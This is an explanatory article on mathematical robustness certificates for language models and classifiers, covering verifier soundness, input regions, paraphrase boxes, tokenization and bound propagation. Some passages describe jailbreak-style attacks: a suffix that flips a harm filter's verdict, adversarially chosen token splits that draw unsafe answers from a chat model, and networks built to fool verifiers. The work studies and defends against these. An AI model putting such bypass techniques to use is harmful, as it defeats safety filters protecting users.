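# What certified input regions can and cannot show about language models

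## What a certificate claims, and how text differs from images

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine learning model keeps some property on every input in a stated set. The model might be a neural network that sorts photographs into ten classes, the set might hold every slightly altered copy of one photograph, and the property might be that the class stays the same. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella built the first system for finding such proofs, but they demonstrated it only on very small networks. Interest widened after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues took an image that a leading classifier labelled correctly and changed its pixels so slightly that a person would typically see no difference. The classifier gave the altered image a different label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term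 "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, however large or small the change.

Ordinary testing cannot rule such inputs out. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that a tester who finds n inputs that break a model knows that at least n exist, while a defender wants to know that at most n exist. A certificate provides that upper bound for a limited set of inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly on images and then extended it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take text as input.

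### The form of the statement

Write f for the model, x for one particular input, R(x) for the region (the set of inputs over which the proof holds) and P for the property. A certificate is then a proof of this statement:

*for every x′ in R(x), P holds of f(x′).*

The region need not surround an example. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions from five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its angle. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is directly ahead and closing. Engineers could define the region of inputs where this applies because each measurement has a physical meaning. Nobody can define the set of all cat photographs or all harmful requests in the same way, so for images and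 text researchers usually take an example x and define a region around it.

For a classifier the property reduces to arithmetic. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose it scores a photograph 7.1 for "cat" and 5.0 for "dog", its runner-up, a margin of 2.1. If no input in the region can shrink the margin over any other class below 0.3, the answer stays "cat" throughout. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, therefore tries to compute a number that the margin never falls below. An exact minimum is rarely within reach, so most verifiers settle for a bound that may lie some way under it. A bound is tight if it lies close to the true minimum. A loose bound can come out negative even where the true margin is safely positive, and then it proves nothing. (Methods that vote over randomly altered copies of an input give their result with a stated statistical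 confidence instead of outright.)

A certificate for an input x covers only the neighbourhood of x. Goodfellow and Papernot count this among the basic limits of the approach, since nobody can list in advance every natural input near which a classifier's output should stay the same. Research papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof also succeeds. That figure describes only the test set, so a new prompt needs its own certificate.

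### Soundness, completeness and the failed attack

A verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Anyone relying on a certificate needs the verifier to be sound. An incomplete verifier only fails to certify some properties that hold.

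The scoring rules of the field's yearly competition reflect that ranking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with one result that the organisers counted as incorrect.

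An attack is a program that searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, anybody can confirm the violation by running the model on that input. If it finds none, such an input may still exist, and the search may have missed it within its budget. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack which reports "safe" whenever it finds nothing is a complete verifier, because it always reports "safe" when no bad input exists, but an unsound one, because it can also report "safe" when one does. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works much like this. It samples the region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports a proof if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers marked only two of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, so its guesses are often right,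 but they are not proofs. One of the competition's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, is designed to expose this kind of mistake. Its designers plant counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so if a tool reports a proof on one of those problems, the proof must be wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences against adversarial examples that later researchers showed to be weaker than first reported. The original evaluations had relied on attacks, and an attack that misses existing adversarial examples makes a model look more robust than it is.

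Soundness can also fail because of mistakes in a certifier or rounding in the network's arithmetic. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness faults in the design and code of earlier certifiers. Rounding matters because a proof normally concerns an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, and in double precision as 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such discrepancies by building networks with a hidden switch that responds to the precision or order of the arithmetic. The ideal network behaves well while a particular deployment of it misbehaves, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed version correctly. An honest developer's network will have no such switch, but the result shows that a claim of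 soundness needs to specify whether it applies to the mathematical formula or to the program that users actually run.

### The pixel ball

In image research the standard region is a small ball of pixel values. A computer stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. The ball of radius 8/255 around an image contains every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 8 of those 255 steps. Mathematicians use "ball" for all points within some distance of a centre. Distance here means the largest change to any single value, so the shape is really a cube. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each number can take up to 17 values within the ball, so the ball holds up to 17³⁰⁷²,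 or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, different images, far too many to test one by one.

The competition report of Ladner and colleagues describes a network, trained with certification in mind, that classifies 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the images. For about a fifth of the test set, the network classifies the original photograph correctly but some image in the ball fools it, so better verification would barely raise the certified accuracy. A wider network at the smaller radius of 2/255 classifies 85.37% correctly and is certified on 60.28%, with 14.33% timed out, so more than half of the gap between correct and certified accuracy is undecided. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports another network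 that kept 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 against four attacks. That network's true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere at or below 73.71%, whereas the certified 35.49% is a lower bound for the first network.

The ball is a sensible region for images for two reasons. First, an attacker can submit the images in it. The proof also covers fractional colour values that no image file can hold, but rounding them to the nearest whole steps gives a real image that is still in the ball. Second, people would give nearly all the images in the ball the same label, so a good classifier should not change its class within the ball.

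Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small test of the claim about labels. Their attacks had fooled the network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify those altered images. The team called an image valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn an object of another class. For an image like that, a proof that the label cannot change would prove that the network mislabels the altered image. Three raters from the research team are thin evidence, and the test covered only images on which the attack had succeeded, but 727 in 10,000 is still consistent with "nearly all".

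Even in vision, the ball was a convenient stand-in for real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues observe that hardly anyone would notice a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this is a large change by any distance measure of this type. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible and found no convincing case, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over.

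### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies commonly have tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table. This row is the token's embedding, a vector that has thousands of components in a large model, and everything the model computes afterwards starts from these vectors. The model then produces a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 steps, each depending on the ones before. A classifier built from the same parts, such as a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, runs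 once and returns a couple of scores, which makes proofs about it much easier.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ sequences of length n. Five tokens give 125 sequences of length three, few enough to run a model on all of them. A vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length twenty. The number of usable prompts may be somewhat smaller, because a system can bar certain tokens from user input and because several sequences can spell out the same text. For example, "unsafe" might be one token, or "un" followed by "safe". The choice of split can affect the model's output even though the text looks the same to a reader. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting text at random instead of in the standard way cut the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8%.

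Text differs from images in how neighbouring values relate, rather than in the number of possible inputs. There are far more possible CIFAR-10 images than twenty-token prompts, and both sets are finite. Raising or lowering a colour value by one step barely changes its meaning, but tokens 4,000 and 4,001 in a vocabulary may be unrelated, and no token lies between them. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with an input that is either "Yes" or "No", which the network receives as 0 or 1. A verifier can handle the two values as separate cases, but this takes far more computation as the options multiply. The usual shortcut is to let the input take any value from 0 to 1, so the proof also has to cover meaningless values such as 0.97. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. A vocabulary is the same kind of input, with tens of thousands of options instead of two.

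Readers are also more likely to notice a changed word than a changed pixel. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, give this as a reason why subtle attacks are harder to construct for text. For certificates, however, the difference is a disadvantage, because swapping a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and so change the correct output.

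### Five tokens in a plane

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and gives each one an embedding with two components, so each token is a point in a plane.

| Token | Position | Distance from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | (2.0, 2.0) | 0 |
| bad | (2.3, 2.4) | 0.5 |
| great | (2.6, 1.2) | 1.0 |
| the | (2.0, −1.0) | 3.0 |
| film | (5.0, 6.0) | 5.0 |

Putting "bad" so close to "good" is realistic. Models learn embeddings from how people use words, and opposites appear in the same contexts, as in "the film was good" and "the film was bad".

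Suppose a verifier proves that a review keeps its positive label when the embedding of "good" is replaced by any vector within a ball of radius 0.4 around it. The ball contains infinitely many vectors, but the only token in it is "good". The only text the proof covers is therefore the original review, which anyone could have checked by running the model once.

A ball of radius 0.6 around "good" also contains "bad". A competent classifier should change its answer somewhere inside that ball, so the certificate should fail, and if it succeeds the classifier has a fault. A ball of radius 1.0 adds "great", the one substitution a user would want covered, but no ball centred on "good" contains "great" without "bad". (A ball of radius 1.1 around "great" does contain "good" and exclude "bad", so the choice of centre matters.) Rounding to the nearest token does not solve the problem, although rounding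 works for pixels. The point (2.18, 2.24) is 0.3 from "good", well within the smallest ball, but only 0.2 from "bad", so it rounds to a token outside that ball.

The one text benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a related geometry at the scale of whole sentences. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a separate model turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains the vectors of a set of reworded versions of the sentence, and a tiny network with one hidden layer of 128 units must give every point in the box the same class. Unlike the ball of radius 0.4, the box is guaranteed to contain those rewordings, but the proof does not show which other sentences fall inside it. The proof also begins at the vector, so the guarantee does not cover the large model that read the sentence.

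### Who can write a vector

Whether the space between tokens matters depends on what an attacker can do. Most chatbot users can only send text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens and the model looks up in its embedding table, so every vector that enters the network is a row of that table. The ball of radius 0.4 covers no attack by such a user, because changing any token moves the input outside the ball.

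Other people can enter vectors directly, either because they run the model on their own machine or because they use a service that accepts embeddings in place of text. They could submit the point (2.18, 2.24), so a certificate over the ball covers inputs they can actually use. But unless the system checks, they can also submit vectors more than 0.4 from "good". Someone with full control of the machine can usually edit the network as well, and the proof applies only to the original network.

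This ability is separate from knowledge of the model, though the two are easy to confuse. Goyal and colleagues, following common usage, describe white-box attackers as having access to the model's parameters and modifying the word embeddings of the input. An attacker who has downloaded a model can use its embeddings to work out which direction would do the most damage, but must still find real tokens that lead that way before sending a prompt to a company's server. Submitting token numbers directly falls between sending text and writing vectors. It lets a user choose the unusual splits that Steger and colleagues studied, while someone typing into a chat window gets whatever split the tokenizer makes.

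Anyone producing or judging a certificate for a language model therefore has four questions to answer. Which texts that someone could send are in the region, and how many are there? Is the bound valid for the model as it runs, and tight enough to prove anything about a region of useful size? What does the property guarantee about the output? Does the region include the threat that prompted the work?

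## Choosing the region and counting the texts in it

A region for a language model can consist of vectors or of token sequences, and the table lists four common kinds of each. The prompt x has n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and E(w) is the embedding of token w. For regions built from lists of permitted tokens, Sᵢ is the list for position i, which includes the original token. The letter z stands for any list of n vectors, one per position, and y for any token sequence.

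| Region | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Embedding ball | every z with ‖z − E(x)‖ ≤ ε |
| Box round listed alternatives | every z whose component zᵢⱼ lies between the smallest and the largest E(w)ⱼ for w in Sᵢ |
| Convex hull of listed alternatives | every z with zᵢ = Σ λ(w)E(w) over the w in Sᵢ, where the weights λ(w) are at least 0 and sum to 1 |
| Enclosure of paraphrases | every vector in the smallest box containing F(p₀), …, F(pₖ), where F turns a whole sentence into one vector, p₀ is the original and p₁ to pₖ are rewordings |
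| Substitution set | every y of length n with yᵢ in Sᵢ at each position |
| Hamming ball | every y of length n with yᵢ ≠ xᵢ at no more than d positions |
| Edit-distance ball | every y that x can become through at most d insertions, deletions and replacements |
| Suffix region | x followed by any sequence of at most d tokens |

The double bars stand for whichever distance the researcher picks. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, distinguish the embedding ball from its discrete counterpart, the set of real texts whose embeddings lie inside it. A proof over the ball also covers those texts. But a classifier may classify every real text in the ball correctly and still change its answer at a vector that belongs to no word. A verifier then has to reject the ball or shrink it until that vector falls outside. Shrinking it also excludes the real texts further out, which are then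 not certified.

To build a box or a hull, somebody first chooses the words it must contain. In the five-token model above, any ball centred on "good" that contains "great" also contains "bad". The box around "good" and "great" runs from 2.0 to 2.6 in the first component and from 1.2 to 2.0 in the second, so it excludes "bad", at (2.3, 2.4). The convex hull of the two words is smaller still, since it is the straight line between them. But a hull can contain a word that nobody chose. For example, "bad" lies on the line between "good" and "film", so the hull of those two words includes it. Hulls also take longer to construct than boxes. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report that the time to construct a hull grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, whereas for a box it grows in proportion to m.

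With regions of token sequences, we don't need to decide which vectors correspond to words. These regions differ in the changes they allow. A substitution set lets every position change at once, but only to listed words. A Hamming ball lets any token replace any other at a few positions, but keeps the length fixed. An edit-distance ball also allows insertions. A suffix region leaves the prompt unchanged and adds tokens after it. It lies inside the edit-distance ball with the same d, because each added token counts as one insertion.

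### Counting

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,257, as in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For a Hamming ball with d = 2, there are 190 ways to pick two positions and 50,256 new tokens for each position, so 190 × 50,256² ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹ texts differ from the prompt in exactly two places. About a million more differ in one. In general, for a prompt of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the ball holds Σ C(n,k)(V − 1)ᵏ texts, where k runs from 0 to d and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n positions.

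A substitution set is simpler to count because the numbers of choices at each position multiply. If each of 20 words has eight alternatives, each position has nine choices, including the original word, and there are 9²⁰ texts in total. A free suffix of six tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 gives 50,257⁶ texts, and including shorter suffixes adds about 0.002%.

| Region around the 20-token prompt | Texts | Time to run them all at a million per second |
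|---|---|---|
| One free replacement | 1.0 million | 1 second |
| One edit of any kind | 2.1 million | 2 seconds |
| Two free replacements | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.6 days |
| Two edits of any kind | 2.1 × 10¹² | 24 days |
| Eight listed alternatives for each word | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385,000 years |
| A free suffix of up to six tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁴ years |

(The counts for edits assume that the 20 tokens all differ. Repeated tokens lower them slightly.)

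For one replacement or one edit, no verifier is needed, because running the classifier on every text gives an exact answer in about half an hour, even at a thousand texts per second. A small, fast classifier can also check every text with two replacements. For larger regions, a proof has to cover many texts at once. Two replacements and six suffix tokens are realistic region sizes. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports certified averages of 2.02 replacements and 6.41 suffix tokens for a harm filter built on GPT-4o.

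The counts are not enough to rank the regions, because none of the large ones contains the others. If each listed word is a single token, the substitution set and the two-replacement Hamming ball share only 12,321 texts: the original, 160 with one listed change, and 12,160 with two. A certificate for 10¹⁹ synonym combinations therefore covers almost none of the Hamming ball, even though the ball contains fewer texts. Someone comparing two certificates has to check which changes each one permits, which the counts do not show.

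The size of a region also depends on whether edits are counted in characters or tokens. A typing error changes one character, and a 100-character prompt has only about 19,000 neighbours one character edit away, counting the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. But one wrong letter can make the tokenizer split a word differently, so one character edit may amount to three or four token edits. A certificate for "edit distance 2" therefore needs to specify the unit.

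### Texts that deserve a different answer

Certificates usually guarantee that the class stays unchanged, which makes sense only if every text in the region deserves the same answer as the original. Inserting one word turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good". If a classifier is certified to keep its positive label for the first review under any single insertion, it must also label the second positive, so the certificate proves that the classifier gets the second review wrong. The same problem arises when the length is fixed, since replacing one word turns "the movie was really good" into "the movie was not good". A substitution set can exclude this change, but only if whoever compiles its lists leaves "not" off them.

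In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) defined this failure precisely. They assume an oracle that always gives the right label, in practice a group of people. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the right label, while an invariance adversarial example changes the right label but not the model's answer. For an input x, ε\*(x) is the size of the smallest change that gives x a different right label. If a certificate holds and its radius exceeds ε\*(x), the region contains an input that the model must get wrong. For "the movie was good" under edit distance, ε\* is 1, the smallest possible change.

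Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Other researchers had published a network with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of at most 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit equals 102/255, nearly thirteen times the 8/255 that is common for photographs. Tramèr's team altered images within this limit, 100 with a program and 50 by hand, trying to turn each digit into another, and showed the results to 40 people. For 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit.

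The certified network kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, which is roughly what the proof implies. Measured against the labels people gave, its accuracy was 63% on those images and 12% on the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, and people no longer saw that digit in most of the hand-made images. Networks do not all share this weakness equally. Among the program's images that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label on 51%, while five networks designed for robustness gave it on between 8% and 27%.

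According to Tramèr and colleagues, such a network does well on ordinary test images because it uses features that predict the label in the dataset and survive large changes, but have little to do with the label outside it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8.

A better measure of distance would remove the problem if it always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label every new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example. Edit distance does not have this property. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that robustness to word swaps in "the movie was good" does not extend to "an enjoyable thriller". The two phrases share no words, so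 the paraphrase is four word edits away, while the negation, "the movie was not good", is only one. Any edit-distance ball around the original phrase that contains the paraphrase therefore also contains the negation.

The digit experiment used images, and there is less evidence on text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small sentiment classifiers with interval bound propagation, a method that computes guaranteed ranges for a network's values and trains the network to keep the same answer across those ranges. The input regions had radii of 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across. They then tested the classifiers on reviews with simple negation. For fully connected networks, the simplest kind, average accuracy was 40% without this training and 39% and 42% with it at the two radii. For convolutional networks, which look at a few neighbouring words at a time, it rose from 38% to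 50% and 47%. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so none of these classifiers understood negation. On reviews that mix praise and criticism, the same training lowered the fully connected networks' accuracy from 47% to below 30%. The results show that a classifier can gain robustness in the embedding ball and still fail on one of the most common ways of reversing a sentence's meaning, though they do not establish that training for certificates makes classifiers worse at negation.

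La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's own proposal starts from linguistic rules. A template such as "This [genre] movie is not [adverb] [negative word]" produces many reviews with one known label, and a model passes if its average accuracy on them is at most a small amount τ below its usual accuracy. Because this test uses an average, a model can pass and still misclassify some of the reviews. But a template is also a substitution set, so a verifier could try to prove that the model gives every filled-in version the template's label, which need not be the label of any original review. Someone still has to decide that label, and the decision can be debatable. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska count this template as positive, but "This horror movie is not incredibly boring" is not obviously praise.

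Safety filters raise a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues observe that adding the suffix "do not answer this question" to a harmful request can change a filter's verdict to harmless, and they conclude that a filter should not be robust to every suffix of 20 tokens. The phrase has five common words, so it probably fits into six tokens as well. The verdict should stay the same if the filter is meant to flag dangerous subjects, because the subject is still there. But if the filter is meant to flag requests for dangerous help, the suffix withdraws the request and the verdict should change. A certificate that the verdict cannot change would then guarantee the wrong result. The developer has to decide what the filter should flag before choosing d.

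### Regions built from rewordings

Casadio and colleagues start with sentences and use them to set the size and shape of the region. They used two sets of questions to a chatbot. One contains 6,800 questions, half of which, such as "Are you a robot?", call for the chatbot to disclose that it is not human. The other mixes medical and non-medical queries. A small classifier in front of the chatbot would recognise the critical questions and send them to a more tightly controlled system.

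To build a region around a question, they first generate altered versions of it. They use simple programs to insert, delete, swap or repeat characters and to drop, repeat or reorder words, and language models to rephrase whole sentences. They then turn each version into a vector and draw a box around the vectors, as in the competition's text benchmark described earlier. (Casadio and colleagues contributed the first such benchmark in 2024.) They rotate the coordinates before drawing the box so that the axes follow the directions in which the vectors spread most, which makes the box tighter. They call the result a semantic subspace.

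They compared these boxes with fixed-size cubes around each question, in a 30-dimensional space. They generated a fresh batch of altered questions and counted how many fell into at least one region. The last column shows how many of the regions ERAN, an incomplete verifier, could verify for an ordinary classifier.

| Questions | Region | New rewordings inside | Regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cube, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% |
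| Robot | cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% |
| Robot | box round word-level changes | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| Medical | cube, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Medical | cube, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Medical | box round rephrased sentences | 28.74% | 50.09% |

The share of successful proofs alone would make the small cubes look excellent. On the medical questions that share is almost 98%, but the cubes contain only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings. The larger cubes contain many more rewordings, but the verifier can prove hardly any of these cubes. For medical questions, the boxes contain barely more rewordings than the larger cubes, but the verifier can prove more of the boxes. For robot questions, the boxes contain more rewordings than the larger cubes, though few proofs succeed. Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share of successful proofs for the robot-question boxes from 1.80% to 11.69%,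 and further training on the hardest points inside them raised it to 45.12%.

The column of new rewordings counts every region, including those without a proof. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only verified boxes. They combined character changes, word changes and rephrasings by Vicuna, an open chatbot, and discarded versions whose vectors differed too much in direction from the original's. With their best classifier, the verifier proved 73.47% of the boxes for medical questions, and those boxes held 70.6% of the altered questions. For robot questions, it proved 21.89% of the boxes, which held 21.65% of the altered questions. The share of rewordings covered was therefore close to the share of boxes proved. The paper uses the same formula to define the rewordings that shape the boxes and those that test them, so these figures are weak evidence about questions from another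 source, such as real users.

Casadio and colleagues also checked how often a verified box contains a sentence of the wrong class, which they call embedding error. They altered the questions outside the critical class in the same ways and looked for any that fell inside a verified box. For medical questions they found none among 12,709. In the worst case for robot questions, 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained wrong-class sentences. Together they held 101 of the 40,270 wrong-class sentences, including "You a chump", altered from "Are you a chump?". Only about 744 of the 3,400 boxes were verified, so the rate among verified boxes is nearer 0.4%.

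This check cannot detect a second kind of error, in which a reworded critical question loses its original meaning. The box is built to contain the reworded sentence, and the method counts it as correct. Vicuna, for example, turned a user's question about whether the other party was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two annotators judged 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. One found the label wrong for 20% of Vicuna's versions of robot questions, and the other for 24%. For the programs that alter characters and words, they marked at most 4.5% wrong but were unsure about up to 11%. These rates are rough because the annotators agreed poorly on which sentences had kept their label, and there were only 50 Vicuna sentences per dataset. They are still far above 0.09%, and they apply to the sentences that define the region, before Casadio and colleagues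 filtered any out.

An edit that preserves the correct response in one task can change it in another. Casadio and colleagues kept negation among their edits for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still calls for disclosure. They dropped it for medical questions, where it would have changed "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee".

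The harm from a text in the box that belongs to the wrong class depends on which class the certificate covers. If the filter is proven to intercept everything in the box, a harmless question inside it gets a needlessly cautious reply. If the filter is proven to pass everything in the box as safe, a dangerous request inside it also passes and is certified as safe. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend verifying only the class that the filter should intercept.

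### One string, many token sequences

The counts above treat a text and its token sequence as the same thing, although several sequences can spell one text. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, write the set of valid tokenizations of a string s as

*T(s) = {(t₁, …, tₖ) : every tᵢ is in the vocabulary, and t₁ to tₖ joined together spell s}.*

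The canonical tokenization of a string is the one the tokenizer itself produces. A string s of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and it can be split or left whole at each gap, so T(s), the set of its possible tokenizations, has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ members. That limit is 32 for "unsafe" and about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ for a sentence of 60 characters. Real vocabularies lack many of the pieces, which makes the actual number smaller, but it still grows exponentially with length.

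Unlike the other regions, T(s) meets the same-answer assumption by construction, because every member spells the same text and so has the same right reply. Steger and colleagues' finding that random splitting lowers accuracy already suggested that models do not treat all members alike. Wolf and colleagues tested the smallest possible change, cutting one token in two. They tried all 526 such cuts in twenty sentences on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and measured the probability the model then assigned to a given continuation. The median cut lowered the probability by about 10%, 39.2% of the cuts raised it, and the worst cut made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Further cuts had growing effects in some sentences and shrinking effects in others, so testing a few random splits is a poor guide to the worst one.

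Changing how a prompt is split can also change whether a model refuses it. Wolf and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 200 harmful requests. None drew an unsafe answer in canonical form, but 40% did when an adversary chose the splits without changing any characters. The team then trained the model to behave on randomly split prompts as it had on the canonical ones. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 2% and 4%, depending on the version of the training, with some loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced it only to 31.5%. All these rates come from attacks on the trained models, so a better search might succeed more often.

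A certified region of token sequences can therefore differ from a region of strings in two ways: it can include sequences that users cannot produce by typing, and it can leave out sequences that they can. Suppose a vocabulary has "unsafe" as a single token but splits "unkind" into "un" and "kind". A Hamming ball around a prompt containing "unkind" includes the sequence in which "safe" replaces "kind". A user who types "unsafe" never produces that sequence, because the tokenizer turns the word into one token. The sequence they do produce is one token shorter than the original, so it lies outside the Hamming ball and the certificate doesn't cover it.

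Other ways of splitting the original prompt into tokens usually fall outside the region too. Cutting one token in two takes two edits, a replacement and an insertion, and makes the prompt longer. The random splits that Wolf and colleagues used for training multiplied the number of tokens by 3.62 on average. At that rate, a 20-token prompt becomes about 72 tokens long and is at least 52 edits from the original, even though its text is the same.

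The right region again depends on what a user can submit. If users can only type text, the certificate only has to cover the canonical sequence of each string in the intended set. If a service accepts token numbers, the certificate has to cover all of T(s) for each string s in that set. Such a service can also convert the tokens back into text and run its own tokenizer on the result, which leaves one sequence per string.

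## Computing a bound over an embedding ball

An embedding ball contains infinitely many vectors, so a verifier cannot run the model on each one. Bound propagation encloses them all in a simple shape, then computes a second shape that contains everything the first layer can produce from the first shape. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the margin. Each shape contains every value the model can produce at that step from vectors in the ball, and possibly others, so the result is sound. Bound propagation methods differ mainly in the shape they use.

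### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which gives every number its own interval. Take the token "good" at (2.0, 2.0) in the five-token model and let each component of its embedding vary by up to 0.2. Suppose a tiny sentiment classifier first computes

*z₁ = e₁ + e₂ − 3 and z₂ = e₁ − e₂*

from the two components e₁ and e₂. It then applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone, to get h₁ and h₂. The margin of "positive" over "negative" is m = h₁ − 2h₂, which equals 1 for "good" itself. Interval bound propagation works through the classifier as follows.

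| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | [1.8, 2.2] |
| z₁ = e₁ + e₂ − 3 | [0.6, 1.4] |
| z₂ = e₁ − e₂ | [−0.4, 0.4] |
| h₁ | [0.6, 1.4] |
| h₂ | [0, 0.4] |
| m = h₁ − 2h₂ | [−0.2, 1.4] |

For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, the rule turns a box with centre c and half-widths r into one with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

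The classifier is safe on the whole box, where its true minimum is 0.2, at (2.2, 1.8), but the interval lower bound of −0.2 is too loose to prove this. The interval calculation combined h₁ = 0.6, which requires e₁ = 1.8, with h₂ = 0.4, which requires e₁ = 2.2. No input gives both values, but the calculation bounds h₁ and h₂ separately and ignores that they come from the same embedding. If each component can vary by r, the interval bound is 1 − 6r and the true minimum is 1 − 4r. Intervals therefore certify this classifier up to a radius of about 0.167, although it is safe up to 0.25.

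The loss of precision can compound from one step to the next. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with two numbers that a network rotates and shrinks at every step while adding a small input of size at most ε. The two numbers never get further than about 4.7ε from zero. But interval propagation has to enclose each rotated box in a larger upright one, so the interval half-width grows by roughly 20% a step and passes 22,000ε after 50 steps. Mathematicians have known about this wrapping effect since the 1960s.

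### Linear bounds and zonotopes

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each quantity by a linear formula instead of by two fixed numbers. In the example, h₁ equals z₁ because z₁ is always positive. For h₂ the verifier uses the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [−0.4, 0.4], so h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.2. It then substitutes backwards from the margin to the input:

*m ≥ z₁ − 2(0.5z₂ + 0.2) = z₁ − z₂ − 0.4 = 2e₂ − 3.4 ≥ 0.2.*

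The component e₁ cancels, and the bound equals the true minimum. When a calculation needs a lower line for a ReLU instead, several slopes are valid. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the best final bound.

A zonotope gives the same cancellation while working forwards. It represents each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here e₁ = 2 + 0.2α₁ and e₂ = 2 + 0.2α₂, so z₂ = 0.2α₁ − 0.2α₂. The ReLU bends at zero, so the verifier adds a third unknown, α₃, to cover the bend and gets h₂ = 0.1 + 0.1α₁ − 0.1α₂ + 0.1α₃. The margin is then 0.8 + 0.4α₂ − 0.2α₃, and its lowest value is again 0.2.

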